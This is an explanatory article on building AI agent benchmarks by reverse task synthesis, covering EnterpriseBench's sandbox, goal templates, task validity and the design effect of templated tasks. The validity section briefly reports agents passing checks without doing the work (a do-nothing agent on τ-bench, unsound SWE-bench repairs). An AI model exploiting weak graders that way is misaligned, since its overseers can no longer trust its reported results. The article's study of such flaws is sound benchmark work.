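# Reverse task synthesis for agent benchmarks: generating tasks from existing records and validating them with experts

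## What an agent task consists of, and what it means to build one in reverse

Reverse task synthesis is a method of writing tasks for AI agents from existing records, such as a company's support tickets and emails. The builder starts with the records and writes a task whose answer they contain, whereas the more familiar order is to think of a question first and then work out the answer. The method is mostly used to make training data for agents and to make benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. The main benchmark case is EnterpriseBench, a set of 500 office tasks from Fujitsu Research, which Vishwakarma, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) presented at the EMNLP conference in *Can LLMs Help You at Work?* Two other projects share the name, but EnterpriseBench always means Fujitsu's below.

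### Agents, tools and environments

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions as well as write text. Software called the harness gives the model a task, then runs the actions the model specifies and returns the results, repeating these two steps until the model stops. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, points out that a test of an agent therefore tests the model and the harness together.

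The agent acts through tools. A tool is a named function that takes a few inputs and does one kind of thing. In EnterpriseBench, one tool looks up an employee's record, another creates an email, and a third creates an entry in a code repository. The request "Create a GitHub repo EnterpriseBench and notify my Manager" requires all three, including the lookup, because the agent has to find the manager's details before it can write the email.

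The environment is whatever the tools read and change. For office work it is usually a sandbox, a simulated company with its own staff list, mailboxes, chats, help desk and access rules, so no real firm has to expose its data. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes such an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. An action *a* moves the environment from its current state *s* to a new state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and the agent receives an observation that may show only a small part of the new state. The agent chooses its next action based on what it has seen and done so far.

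The important word there for someone building tests is "partially", because a fact can be in the company's database and still be unavailable to the agent. There may be no tool that returns it, or the persona (the employee in whose name the agent works, with a set role and access rights) may not be allowed to see it. A task is grounded only if identifiable records support it and the agent can access them.

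### The four parts of a task

Rana and Ivanov (2026), in *Anchor*, a paper on generating office tasks from a single formal specification, divide an agent task into four parts:

- The **instruction** is the text that the agent receives.
- The **environment** is the initial state of the software in which the agent works.
- The **oracle solution** is a worked solution, known to the builder, that should receive full marks.
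- The **verifier** is the program, query or model that inspects the result and decides whether it counts as a success.

This division is common. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the same four components for Terminal-Bench, a widely used test of command-line work, and *SkillsBench* (2026) lists them for its own tasks. The SkillsBench team accepts a task only after its oracle solution passes the verifier in full. A passing oracle shows both that the task can be solved and that the verifier can recognise a solution.

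When the task is a question with a short answer, the oracle solution is just the ground truth, which is the answer or final state that the benchmark counts as correct. EnterpriseBench supplies a ground truth for the whole task and for each subtask, which is a single step tied to one tool and one data source.

Verifiers for tasks that change something should check the environment and ignore what the agent says about it. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with the message that the flight is booked, but success depends on whether the database now holds a reservation.

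The four parts also have to agree with each other, and often they don't. An audit of Terminal-Bench found a problem that Anthropic also describes. The instruction asks for a script without saying where to put it, but the tests look for it in one particular place, so an agent that did everything right can fail. Rana and Ivanov call this kind of disagreement artifact drift. They attribute it to how tasks are built, since the instruction and the verifier usually come from separate processes and nobody compares them until afterwards.

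### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, reduce the soundness of a benchmark to two conditions. Task validity holds when a task is solvable if and only if the agent has the ability that the task is supposed to measure. Outcome validity holds when a positive result from the verifier truly indicates that the agent did the task. Together they make a chain:

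ability ⇔ success at the task ⇔ a pass from the verifier

An agent without the ability a task is meant to test may still succeed, and an agent with that ability may find the task impossible. Grading can also be wrong, passing a failed attempt or failing a good one.

The best-known break in the first link comes from τ-bench, a benchmark that includes a simulated airline service desk. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as a request to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. An agent that returns an empty response also leaves the ticket unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that this do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, passed 35%. They classify the case as a problem of task validity, since the pass required no knowledge of ticketing rules. Rana and Ivanov cite the same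 38% and fault the verifier for accepting empty responses. I think both are right if "success" is left vague, because the first reading takes success to be an unchanged booking and the second takes it to be a justified refusal. The line between the two conditions therefore depends on how precisely the builder has defined success.

The standard example for the second link is SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair real bugs and hand-checked unit tests grade the repairs. Earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite found that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks without a correct repair. A grader can also fail a good solution. On τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution did, and Anthropic reports that the model failed the task as written.

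These lapses are common. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed in 2025, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity.

### Two directions of construction

Suppose that a simulated company has this (invented) ticket log, and that a builder wants a task for Deniz, who works in IT support.

| Ticket | Raised by | Handled by | Priority | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
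| T-101 | Mara | Deniz | high | 3 March |
| T-102 | Ivo | Deniz | low | 3 March |
| T-103 | Mara | Deniz | high | 3 March |
| T-104 | Deniz | Lena | high | 3 March |

In question-first construction, the author starts with a question Deniz might plausibly ask, such as "Which of my tickets are past their deadline?" The log has no deadlines, so the author can either drop the question or add a column of deadlines and make sure the new dates don't contradict any email that mentions those tickets.

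In reverse task synthesis, the builder reads the log first, then writes a question to fit an answer found there. The question is based on a goal template, a reusable statement of a work goal with blanks for the particulars. One of EnterpriseBench's templates for IT begins "Get all my tickets on [date] with 'high' priority". The log has suitable rows for 3 March, so the builder fills in that date. The task becomes "Which high-priority tickets do I have from 3 March?", and the answer is T-101 and T-103.

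Deniz raised ticket T-104, but Lena is handling it, so it is unclear whether it counts as one of Deniz's tickets. If the builder was thinking of the "handled by" column, the ground truth contains two IDs, and an agent that reads "my tickets" more broadly will report three and be marked wrong. One of EnterpriseBench's published tasks asks for urgent issues "I'm involved with", and T-104 surely belongs in the list under that wording. The ground truth can also be too short if the builder, or the model doing the builder's work, saw only part of the log, even though the tickets it lists are real.

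Building a task in reverse makes it likely that the records contain an answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the wording picks out only that answer or that the agent's tools can reach it. Vishwakarma and colleagues write that the procedure "ensures" grounded and verifiable tasks, which is too strong, since their own expert reviewers rejected some of the tasks it produced. Another drawback is that the builder starts from whatever is on file rather than from what people want to know, as an author who writes the question first would.

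### Where the name comes from

The name comes from work on training data. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OS-Genesis*, introduced "reverse task synthesis" in December 2024 as a way to teach agents to operate phone apps and websites. Such agents learn from trajectories, which are step-by-step records of screens, actions and instructions. The usual way to get trajectories was to write a list of tasks and have people or models carry them out, and Sun and colleagues objected that the list limits the variety of what comes back. They turned the order round:

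1. A rule-based program works through the interface of an Android emulator or a Chrome browser by clicking, typing and scrolling, with no task in mind. GPT-4o helps only where a text field needs plausible content. Each action leaves a triple: the screen before, the action, and the screen after.
2. GPT-4o turns each triple into a low-level instruction. If a click opened a menu, the instruction might be "click the dropdown to display options".
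3. GPT-4o then proposes a larger goal that this step could serve, such as "configure application settings".
4. A model attempts the larger goal from the start, and its attempt becomes a trajectory.
5. A second model, again built on GPT-4o, scores the trajectory from 1 to 5 for completion and coherence. The chance that training draws on a trajectory is its score divided by the sum of all the scores, so a 4 turns up twice as often as a 2.

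Agents trained on this data did better than agents trained on data from predefined tasks. For a benchmark builder, though, the third step is a risk, because the goal it produces is a guess. The program observed a single click on a menu, not anyone configuring the settings, and inferred what the click might be for. The method therefore needs the fourth and fifth steps. These steps can tolerate errors in training data, because a failed trajectory still teaches the learner something about the app, and a low score makes that trajectory appear less often. A benchmark can't tolerate such errors, because if the ground truth is wrong, every agent that does the task correctly is marked wrong.

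In 2025, Vishwakarma and colleagues used the name for a rather different method. A language model starts from a goal template and the context, meaning the records given to the task generator, and frames a task "whose subgoals and answers are already embedded in the context". No program explores anything. They cite OS-Genesis for a training procedure elsewhere in the paper, but not where they use the name, so it is unclear whether they borrowed it or arrived at it independently.

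### Rival uses

Other researchers have since used "reverse" for several things, and a reader who searches for the term will run into all of them.

The definition in the June 2026 survey by Li and colleagues is closest to that of OS-Genesis. The survey reserves "reverse synthesis" for methods in which an agent first explores an environment and a model then writes the task. It includes both OS-Genesis and BAGEL, an earlier system, in this category, so the idea is older than the name. It classifies methods that use existing resources as seeds for new tasks as "resource transformation". By these definitions, EnterpriseBench would not count as reverse synthesis.

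A second group starts from a chain of tool calls. *ToolSpace* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a model writes a task from a chain that has already run successfully and from the changes that chain made. The task leaves out the tool names and their order, and the chain is in effect its oracle solution. The pipeline also generates checks on the final state, key moments during the run and the returned results, and it keeps a task only if a rerun of the chain passes every check.

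In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) criticize the wider family of methods that work back from tool calls, which they call "tool-centric reverse-synthesis." For example, someone sees a balance check followed by a transfer and writes the matching request "Pay my bill." Because the calls succeeded, the task never involves insufficient funds or a missing approval, so an agent trained on such tasks gets little practice at handling refusals. Zeng, Lu and colleagues call their own method, which searches for solutions inside a database that enforces the rules, "forward" synthesis. Their criticism of reverse synthesis partly applies to tasks built from records. If every task starts from an answer on file, the builder has to add unanswerable tasks deliberately, and these make up 5% of EnterpriseBench.

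The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), published in November by Shanghai AI Laboratory and partner institutions, uses "reverse" in two senses. For tool use, it uses the word as ToolSpace does. For web search, "reverse" means taking an existing query, reducing it to a reusable structure and filling that structure with facts about a recent topic. The report calls generation from verified facts "forward". EnterpriseBench doesn't fit neatly into either web search category, because it starts from facts but also has a reusable structure. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) uses "two-step reverse synthesis" to mean writing the grading criteria first and deriving the task from them.

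What these uses have in common is only that the instruction comes late. They differ in what comes before it: an explored screen, a finished chain of tool calls, an old query, a set of grading criteria. From here on, reverse task synthesis has the EnterpriseBench sense: starting from existing context and a goal template, and wording a task whose subgoals and answer that context already contains. The work then goes in this order:

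1. Choose the records and prepare them, so that the same person or product matches across sources.
2. Write the goal templates with people who know the jobs.
3. Pick a persona and a template, pull the relevant records, find the entities in them (tickets, people) and the relations between those entities (who raised which ticket), split the goal into subtasks and word the task.
4. Fix the ground truth and build the verifier.
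5. Remove tasks that the records don't support or that the agent's tools cannot solve.
6. Remove tasks that an agent can pass by guessing or by doing nothing.
7. Have experts attempt the remaining tasks and judge whether they are correct and realistic.

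## Choosing and preparing the records

Few companies will share their files, which would be the obvious source of records. When the software company SAP (2025) released SALT, a set of linked business tables for AI researchers, it cited privacy and confidentiality as obstacles to sharing such data. SALT contains anonymized data from just one customer. Benchmark builders therefore either find other material or use real records and keep them private. They have five main kinds of material to choose from.

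| Material | What speaks for it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Public data recast as one company's records | Real text and figures, in bulk, that anyone may inspect | Links between the sources, which come from unrelated places |
| Wholly generated records | The builder knows the facts in them and can publish everything | The disorder of real files |
| Logs of real work sessions | Requests that employees actually made | Permission to publish, and often a known right answer |
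| Successive versions of real files | The state before a piece of work and the state after it | A statement of what the person was trying to do |
| Database schemas | Explicit links that a program can follow | The emails and chats around the tables |

A schema is the plan of a database's tables and the links between them. EntWorld, a 2026 benchmark of office software, generates tasks from schemas, and the EnterpriseBench team drew up a similar plan by hand.

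### The EnterpriseBench sandbox

Vishwakarma and colleagues took the first route, with help from ten experts in the fields that the sandbox covers. They worked from two plans, both modelled on Salesforce's CRMArena benchmark. One is an entity-relationship diagram, which sets out the kinds of records and how they refer to each other. The other is a staff hierarchy. They filled in the plans as follows:

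1. The experts named the data that each department needs. For sales, the list includes support chats, product reviews, invoices, purchase orders and shipping records.
2. The team collected public data to match: Amazon sales data, GitHub code, help-desk tickets, TechCrunch articles for the company blog, and Stack Overflow posts for an in-house question board.
3. Programs parsed the data. They pulled customers and products out of the reviews, for example, and matched them to the sales tables.
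4. The team linked entries to employees by experience, skills and role, so that a customer's problem went to a suitable member of the support staff.
5. GPT-4o reworded the entries with details of the simulated company.
6. GPT-4o also wrote chats and emails around the records. In one chat, two engineers discuss a repository that one of them maintains. In another, a sales representative answers a customer's review with a proposed fix.

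The staff come from a dataset of LinkedIn profiles that other researchers had used to study fake profiles. Vishwakarma and colleagues kept the profiles that suited their departments, divided each department into associates, team leads, managers and directors in the ratio 4:3:2:1, and added salaries, leave records and joining dates. Every department therefore has one director for every four associates, which is a strange ratio for a company.

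The fourth step creates many of the relations that tasks later depend on. For example, the team assigns code from GitHub to an engineer in the sandbox, though someone else wrote it. That assignment can be used in a question about who owns the repository, as long as nothing in the text contradicts it, such as a code comment naming the original author.

It is harder to say how large the sandbox is, because the paper gives two sets of counts.

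| Records | Count in the main text | Count in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Emails | 4,500 | 7,000 |
| Code entries | 1,000 | 30,198 |
| Customer and sales records | 30,195 | 30,727 |
| Company blog posts | 1,000 | 39,115 |
| Question-board posts | 5,000 | 8,398 |
| Staff records | 1,260 | 1,265 |
| Clients and vendors | 800 | 800 |
| IT tickets | 163 | 163 |
| Policy documents | 24 | 24 |

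The larger figures may include records that the team gathered but later discarded. That would fit the blog posts better than the emails, which the team generated itself and had less reason to discard. Counting the released files would show how much material an agent must search. Both sets of figures include only 163 IT tickets, which is a small number on which to base a whole department's tasks.

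Each data source also has a file of access rules, which a language model drafted and human experts checked. Permission depends on the employee's level in the hierarchy (9 to 14), the department, the task and the sensitivity of the data. For example, everyone can use the company's social platform, but only certain technical teams and their managers can open code repositories. When an agent searches, the system retrieves the matching records and then filters out those the persona may not see.

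Reading such rules is not enough to check them. According to the paper's description, only the owner and senior employees can open a repository, and a colleague from the same department gets the reply "Access Denied". But in the sample code, any engineer at level 10 or above, which is all but the lowest of the six levels, can read and change the repository. A builder who relied on the description could write a task that the agent is supposed to refuse, but the software would let the agent carry it out.

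### Records written from scratch

Builders who generate their records don't have to join unrelated sources. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025) introduced HERB, a dataset about a fictional software company that follows nine scripted workflows, three for each stage of a product's life. In one of them, an analyst, a product manager and an architect each draft a document, and colleagues discuss the drafts on Slack before the three revise them. The scripts keep the records consistent with each other, but they only fit software companies, so a dataset about a hospital or a bank would need new ones.

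Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *WINSYN*, replace the scripts with a short narrative, such as a set of release notes, which a model expands in stages. They considered letting simulated employees pursue their goals freely and decided against it. Such simulations tend to wander, and afterwards nobody knows the correct answer to a question about them. Their pipeline, WinSyn, plans everything from the top down:

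1. A model invents a company with 20 to 25 employees around the narrative.
2. It divides the project into five to ten large pieces of work, each with five to ten tasks, and records which depend on which.
3. For each task and each working day, it writes a diary entry: who did what, what held them up, and who solved the problem.
4. It writes questions and answers from the diaries. A checking model looks for claims that the diaries don't support, and the pipeline rewrites or drops the answers that contain them. The surviving answers are then final.
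5. Only now does it write the emails, one thread per task. They may add detail but may not change an answer.
6. It traces each sentence of an answer to a diary entry, and from there to an email.

The pipeline then adds distracting messages, such as out-of-office replies, threads from a team whose project has a similar name, and threads where someone makes a mistake and later corrects it.

The agent under test sees the emails but never the diaries, so an answer can be true in the simulated company but ungrounded if the fact it relies on never appeared in an email. This could easily happen, because the pipeline writes no email for a day when the diary shows no progress, problems or collaboration. The tracing in the last step would reveal such answers. The four datasets that Sutradhar and colleagues built this way are small, with 127 to 181 emails and 22 to 28 questions each. They contain no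 chats, though the design allows for them.

*DRBench* (2025), a benchmark from ServiceNow Research for agents that write research reports, gives the builder even tighter control. Its pipeline has five stages, with people reviewing the model's output along the way:

1. A model invents a company and a persona.
2. Reviewers choose a public web page on a relevant topic, and a model extracts facts from it. One such fact might be that grocers need a plan for tracing their products.
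3. A model proposes research questions, and reviewers pick one and refine it.
4. A model invents private facts that help to answer the question, such as what the tracing plan would cost this company. It also invents plausible facts that don't help.
5. A model outlines a file for each private fact, inserts the fact into a suitable section, and fills the rest with realistic but irrelevant text.

The result is 100 tasks with 1,093 known facts for agents to find. Strictly, this is question-first construction, since the question exists before the private files do. But planting facts would work just as well for a builder who wanted the records first, and the builder would know exactly where each fact is. The drawback, as Sutradhar and colleagues point out, is that the chats and emails exist only to hold planted facts. Nobody in them changes their mind, so an agent never has to work out which of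 two statements is current.

### Logs of real work sessions

For *EnterpriseClawBench*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had access to an archive of real work sessions from March to May 2026, in which employees at an AI startup with more than 100 staff used an agent. Employees sent requests in private or group chats and uploaded files, and the agent returned its files as downloads.

Splitting and merging the conversations produced 5,291 candidate tasks, of which 852 (about 16%) were kept. Among the published examples of rejects, one message was a single question mark. Another asked for a report on a recorded conversation, but the pipeline couldn't find the transcript, so an agent's failure would have shown only that the file was missing. A third depended on an online article that did not load reliably. A fourth asked for something to be delivered automatically, and even the original agent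 had to ask what the employee meant.

A model rewrote each of the remaining records as a single, self-contained request. One employee's request for a daily project report, for example, was spread over several messages that included quoted group chat, account codes and system noise. The model shortened it from 4,803 characters to 1,859. The pipeline also wrote grading criteria for each task and did a trial run to check that input files could be loaded and output files retrieved. Zhong and colleagues audited a subset of 120 tasks by hand.

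These tasks reflect what employees wanted better than any template could, but the filters favour requests that don't need follow-up questions or live web pages. A log also lacks a certified answer, since the agent's recorded output may have been wrong.

The data remain private because they include internal conversations, attachments and business documents. Preparation also makes them more sensitive than the original logs. Web addresses and file paths in the logs were often redacted, and a task that depends on a redacted link cannot run, so the pipeline restores the link when the rest of the session points to exactly one candidate. Zhong and colleagues publish the procedure and some heavily masked examples instead of the data, so other researchers can copy the method but can't inspect the 852 tasks or run a new model on them.

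### Successive versions of real files

Two versions of a file show what someone did to it. *Finch* (2025), a benchmark of finance and accounting work, uses old spreadsheets from the energy company Enron and from EUSES, a research collection, in this way. GPT-5 compares consecutive versions, describes the changes and suggests what kind of work they represent. Experts then decide whether the changes form a coherent piece of work or are incidental edits. If they accept a case, they write the instruction and edit both files until no unrelated changes remain.

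Finch also uses emails. Threads in which someone states a goal and attaches the files from before and after were rare, though its builders had hoped for many. Usually, an expert had to find or make a missing file, or infer the goal from the changes. The benchmark's 172 workflows took over 700 hours of expert time, about four hours each.

For a finished workbook with no surviving history, *Back to the Future* (2026) offers a way to estimate one. It treats the workbook *W* as raw data *D* plus a set *C* of things built on the data, such as formulas and charts. Stripping these away gives possible earlier states. The method then chooses a starting state and a target with

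*W*<sub>in</sub> ⊂ *W*<sub>out</sub> ⊆ *W*

and generates an instruction that leads from the first to the second. Everything in the target comes from a real workbook. But the subset signs mean that the imagined analyst only ever adds things, whereas the Enron and EUSES files also contain corrected errors and revised assumptions.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WorkBorne*, look for tasks in what they call artifact transitions, but these are not changes between two versions of the same file. Their method, which they built to produce training data, pairs separate files from the web and imagines the work that might connect them:

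1. An agent collects related files on a professional topic, such as data engineering. The topics come from 1,061 descriptions of agent skills.
2. For each persona, an agent selects some files as inputs and different files as examples of the intended result.
3. An agent infers what work would lead from the first set to the second. One pair consists of a library that schedules flashcard reviews and a separate flashcard app, and the inferred task is to adapt the scheduler to the app.
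4. Another agent refines or rejects pairs that don't support the task or that need no real work.
5. Further agents write the instruction, set up the files and write the grading criteria. They also remove anything from the example files that would give away the solution.

This gave 7,882 tasks, and 98.8% of their files are direct copies of what the agent had collected. The files are real, but the work the tasks describe is a guess, just as the purpose of a click is a guess in OS-Genesis. Finch's experts also have to infer what an analyst wanted, but they can see what the analyst did.

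### How the records go wrong

Real records often contradict each other, and a builder shouldn't remove every contradiction. In one of the startup's tasks, part of the work is comparing two versions of a spreadsheet, one of which is full of error codes. Sutradhar and colleagues sensibly suggest that a later record may reverse an earlier one if the records also explain the reversal. A contradiction is harmful when nothing in the records resolves it, because a question about it then has two defensible answers. Generated records have their own kind of contradiction, the "future leak", in which the description of an early piece of work mentions something that hasn't happened yet.

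In *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows*, Ding, Ai and colleagues (2026) show how to track facts that change. They wrote rule-based programs to extract promises, obstacles, customer bugs and other items from the HERB data, each with a date, a link to its source and a link to whatever later changed it. In one project, Hannah promises something in a chat and later shares the code that fulfils the promise. Emma is in the chat but neither writes nor reviews the code. The promise is then closed, but no record shows that Emma knows this.

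Working out the project's current state in advance is worth the effort. When Ding and colleagues gave the model gpt-5.6-sol exactly the right evidence for each question, it scored 66.9 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missing and wrong items. When they added the worked-out state of the project, it scored 78.1. A builder who leaves a model to infer that state while it writes the ground truth can expect some of the same mistakes in the answer key.

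Excessive tidiness is harder to spot because no single record is wrong, but it shows when the records are compared with real files. The average Finch workflow involves eight sheets, and the largest has 91. The sheets have merged cells, blank rows and nested headers. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, two experts rated the realism of workspaces from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had produced them. Workspaces that a model had written to suit an instruction averaged 2.84, while those with real files averaged 4.17 or 4.46, depending on the method. Size may explain part of the gap. In the larger sets that the experts' samples came from, the model-written workspaces averaged about 11 files and the others roughly 280 to 350. Sutradhar and colleagues acknowledge that they never measured how closely their emails resemble real ones, for example in length or response times. A builder with even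 a small sample of real mail can make that comparison.

Both public sources and company logs can leak private data. A LinkedIn profile may describe a living person, and EnterpriseBench adds invented salaries and leave records to such profiles. If a real name were left in, the sandbox would contain false personal information about that person.

Finally, a builder may mistake one company's habits for general practice. Zhong and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other organizations. Marketing and finance tasks were among the hardest, and when the team read them, they found that many depended on the startup's own conventions. A low score on the finance tasks could mean that an agent is bad at finance or that it doesn't know how this firm does things. Telling these apart would require records from a second company. Tasks set in an invented company have the same problem because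 they reflect the builder's own habits.

### Checks to run before generating any task

**Consistency across sources.** The easiest test is to look up every employee, product and repository ID that appears in one source in the source that defines it. For example, Deniz and Lena from the invented ticket log in the introduction should both be on the staff list, in IT, with joining dates before 3 March. WinSyn applies a similar test to its project plans, requiring any document a task needs to be listed among the outputs of an earlier task. A program can run all of these checks without a language model. For free text, a model or a person then needs to compare each ticket with the emails about it. DRBench's reviewers spot-check the generated files for contradictions.

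The builder should check that the agent's tools can return each kind of record by requesting a known example of each. EnterpriseBench's sandbox, for example, contains invoices, purchase orders, clients and vendors, but its published tool list includes no tool for any of them. Unless some other tool returns these records, the agent could not complete a task about an unpaid invoice, even though the data supports it. Search settings can also limit what the agent sees. The retriever behind the policy-document tool returns a single result, so the agent may see only half of an answer spread over two pages.

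**Access rules.** Each access rule needs at least one persona who should get in and one who shouldn't. The most useful personas are those at the boundary, such as engineers at levels 9 and 10 for a rule that separates those levels. Builders should test access in the software itself, not against the written policy. They should also distinguish between what an employee may open and what the employee has seen. For example, Emma may have permission to read Hannah's code, but a task that begins "What have I missed?" depends on whether she has read it.

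Personal data has to be removed before a model starts writing tasks, because the model may copy any detail it sees into a question. Each person needs the same substitute name in every source, including email addresses and file names, or the tickets will no longer match the emails. Zhong and colleagues also advise companies to obtain proper authorization, restrict access to the data, and log what they redact and restore. The consistency check should then run again, since replacing names can break links between records.

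## Writing the goal templates

A model given only the prepared records can't distinguish useful tasks from pointless ones. For example, the ticket log from the introduction supports the question "How many of my tickets have odd numbers?" The answer, two, is easy to check but not useful to IT support staff. A goal template records the judgement of someone who knows the job, such as that support staff look up urgent tickets by date. The pipeline then searches for an employee and a date for which the log holds an answer.

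A benchmark can measure only the kinds of work that its goal templates cover. Expert review of the finished tasks can remove bad ones, but it can't add kinds of work that the templates leave out.

### From a job description to a template

Vishwakarma and colleagues based their goals on release 29.2 of O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The *Task Statements* file in the current release, 31.0, lists 18,838 duties, each belonging to exactly one occupation. A duty is "core" if its relevance rating is at least 67% and its mean importance is at least 3.0, and "supplemental" otherwise. The list is a good starting point because it includes dull duties that an expert might forget to mention.

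An O\*NET duty is too broad to serve as a template. For example, O\*NET lists maintaining employment records on events such as hiring, leaves and promotions as a duty of human resources specialists. A template writer has to choose one event (say, a promotion), the record it changes (the salary) and the details that vary from task to task (the employee). These choices could produce this EnterpriseBench template: "Update the Salary of employee [Employee ID] to $150000". This derivation is a reconstruction, since Vishwakarma and colleagues don't trace individual templates to duties. They wrote the templates by hand, and domain experts reviewed them repeatedly for relevance and practicality. They publish ten examples, two for each of five departments, but don't give the total number of templates.

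The examples differ widely in how much they leave open:

- "List the names of all the GitHub repositories owned by [Employee ID]" has one blank, and a lookup gives the answer.
- The salary template also has one blank. Because the amount is fixed, every task made from it gives somebody a salary of $150,000.
- "Send an email about Performance Management" has no blanks and settles almost nothing. The model must decide who receives the email and whether it announces a review or chases a late form.

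When the model writes the final task, it is prompted to "just rephrase the primary goal" and keep the intent. That works for the repository template, but the email template contains hardly any intent.

One of the sales templates is ambiguous in a different way. The goal is to find the details of a named product "with the most reviews from customers". The agent only has to look the product up if the task includes its name, but otherwise has to count reviews first, which is harder.

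Templates can also conflict with later filters. EnterpriseBench's automatic checklist requires tasks to concern only the requesting employee's own data. Taken literally, that rules out the salary template and most other human resources work, because it involves other people's data. A builder should compare the templates with the filters before generating tasks, or a filter may remove a whole category of work that the experts wanted.

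### Other sources of goals

In EnterpriseBench, people write the templates and a model fills them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaaS-Bench*, a benchmark of 106 tasks in 23 web-based business applications, have a model write the templates and people criticize them:

1. For each of six fields, such as healthcare administration, the team picks typical roles and turns their daily work into task seeds. A seed states the goal, the applications involved, the evidence the agent should find, how the steps depend on each other and what a verifier must check.
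2. Claude Opus 4.6, in the role of Builder, expands the seed into a template with a scenario, reference steps and an expected outcome.
3. A human Challenger from the field looks for ambiguous instructions, impossible steps, outcomes that nobody could verify and work that no professional would do.
4. A senior Refiner accepts the template, rejects it or returns it with instructions for the next round.
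5. The Builder fills an accepted template with actual accounts, records and files, and the result goes through the same criticism and revision.

Many tasks needed two or three rounds, and only 45% of candidates passed the full review. The low yield suggests that even a strong model with a detailed seed can't be left to decide what professional work looks like.

The reviewers also watch for three faults. The first is a final step that files a summary in a customer database only to bring in another application. The second is a task whose steps in different applications are unrelated. The third is an instruction that dictates so much exact wording that reproducing it becomes the hard part.

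Seeds depend on what their writers believe people do at work, and usage data can correct those beliefs. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft benchmark of 206 email and calendar tasks, started from counts of what people had asked a prototype Outlook agent to do. Searching and summarizing messages were the most common requests, followed by scheduling meetings, while setting up mail filters ranked seventh.

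The finished benchmark doesn't follow those frequencies closely. Its first 40 tasks came from operations at which the prototype had failed, and later batches filled gaps until each of the 16 categories had at least eight tasks. As a result, there are 10 tasks about filters and only 12 about changing the calendar. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the counts guided the choice of topics and don't show that the benchmark matches real use. Usage counts are also biased because people ask an agent for what they expect it to handle, so the counts leave out work that people never thought of delegating.

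*Agent-R²* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its goals from web text. The pipeline matches each passage to an occupational category and gives a model the O\*NET activities for that category as a guide. The model discards passages that don't describe a workflow or don't involve files. It turns the rest into blueprints that list the information needed, the file types and the expected outputs. The pipeline then searches for public files that fit each blueprint. It produced 4,000 tasks from 10,000 passages.

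Those tasks are training data, and this source suits that use because it produces thousands of different goals without anyone writing them. It is weaker for a benchmark, because a passage about a piece of work is poor evidence that the work is common or important. Practitioners would still have to review the blueprints and choose among them.

### Narrow templates and broad ones

The main decision is how much a template should fix. *ClawForge* (2026), a system that generates tests for command-line agents, fixes nearly everything. Each template describes one scenario, with slots for details such as a city, a recipient or a due date. The advantage is that the same validators grade every version, so the builder has to get them right only once. But the versions differ mainly in surface details, and a mistake in a validator spoils every version.

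In *AgentMercury* (2026), which generates simulated business environments, 8.3% of tasks have a near-duplicate, meaning another task whose description scores above 0.99 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. Much of this repetition comes from shared templates. However, tasks with similar wording can require different work. *AgentMercury* also found that its tasks differ mostly in the tools available to the agent, which the descriptions barely reflect. For a related reason, *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) judges coverage by sequences of tool calls.

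A broad template avoids near-duplicate tasks, but it leaves the model to fill in details that the template was supposed to specify. If the records don't mention performance reviews, a model asked for an email about one may invent an occasion for it, and the task will not be grounded in the records.

One compromise is to write the variety into the template. A template for Deniz could read "Find my high-priority tickets from [date] and [list them / write to whoever raised them / reassign them]". The three versions need different tools, and an expert can approve each in advance. Such templates take longer to write, but the model still only fills in details.

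### Why 500 tasks can be worth 91

Near-copies make a benchmark look more precise than it is. If an agent can't work out how to find the owner of a repository, it will probably fail every task from the repository template, so the tenth failure adds little information. *SCOPER* (2026), a benchmark of simulated household robots, has ten tasks per basic template in each of two simulators. In one simulator, GPT-6 Astra's success rate ranged from 0% on one template to 100% on another.

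The survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect measures the loss. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to safety tests whose prompts come from a small number of templates, and it works the same way for office tasks. Let *n* be the number of tasks, *m* the number per template, and ρ the correlation between the results of two tasks from the same template. Then

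design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

effective number of tasks = *n* / design effect

Suppose that a benchmark has 500 tasks, ten from each of 50 templates, and that ρ is 0.5. (These figures are invented, apart from the 500.) The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the effective number of independent tasks is 500 / 5.5, or about 91. For an agent that succeeds 40% of the time, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / *n*), which is about 2.2 percentage points when *n* is 500 and 5.1 when *n* is 91.

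| Correlation within a template | Design effect | Effective number of tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 points |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 263 | 3.0 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 91 | 5.1 points |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 6.9 points |

A 95% interval of roughly 36% to 44% becomes one of 30% to 50%.

Generating more tasks from the same templates hardly helps. With 1,000 tasks from the 50 templates, the effective number rises only from 91 to 95, and it can never exceed 50 / 0.5 = 100, however many tasks the pipeline adds. With 1,000 tasks from 100 templates, the effective number would be 182. Since a pipeline like EnterpriseBench's can produce a task in under a minute and a half, experts' time is better spent on writing new templates than on checking more tasks from old ones.

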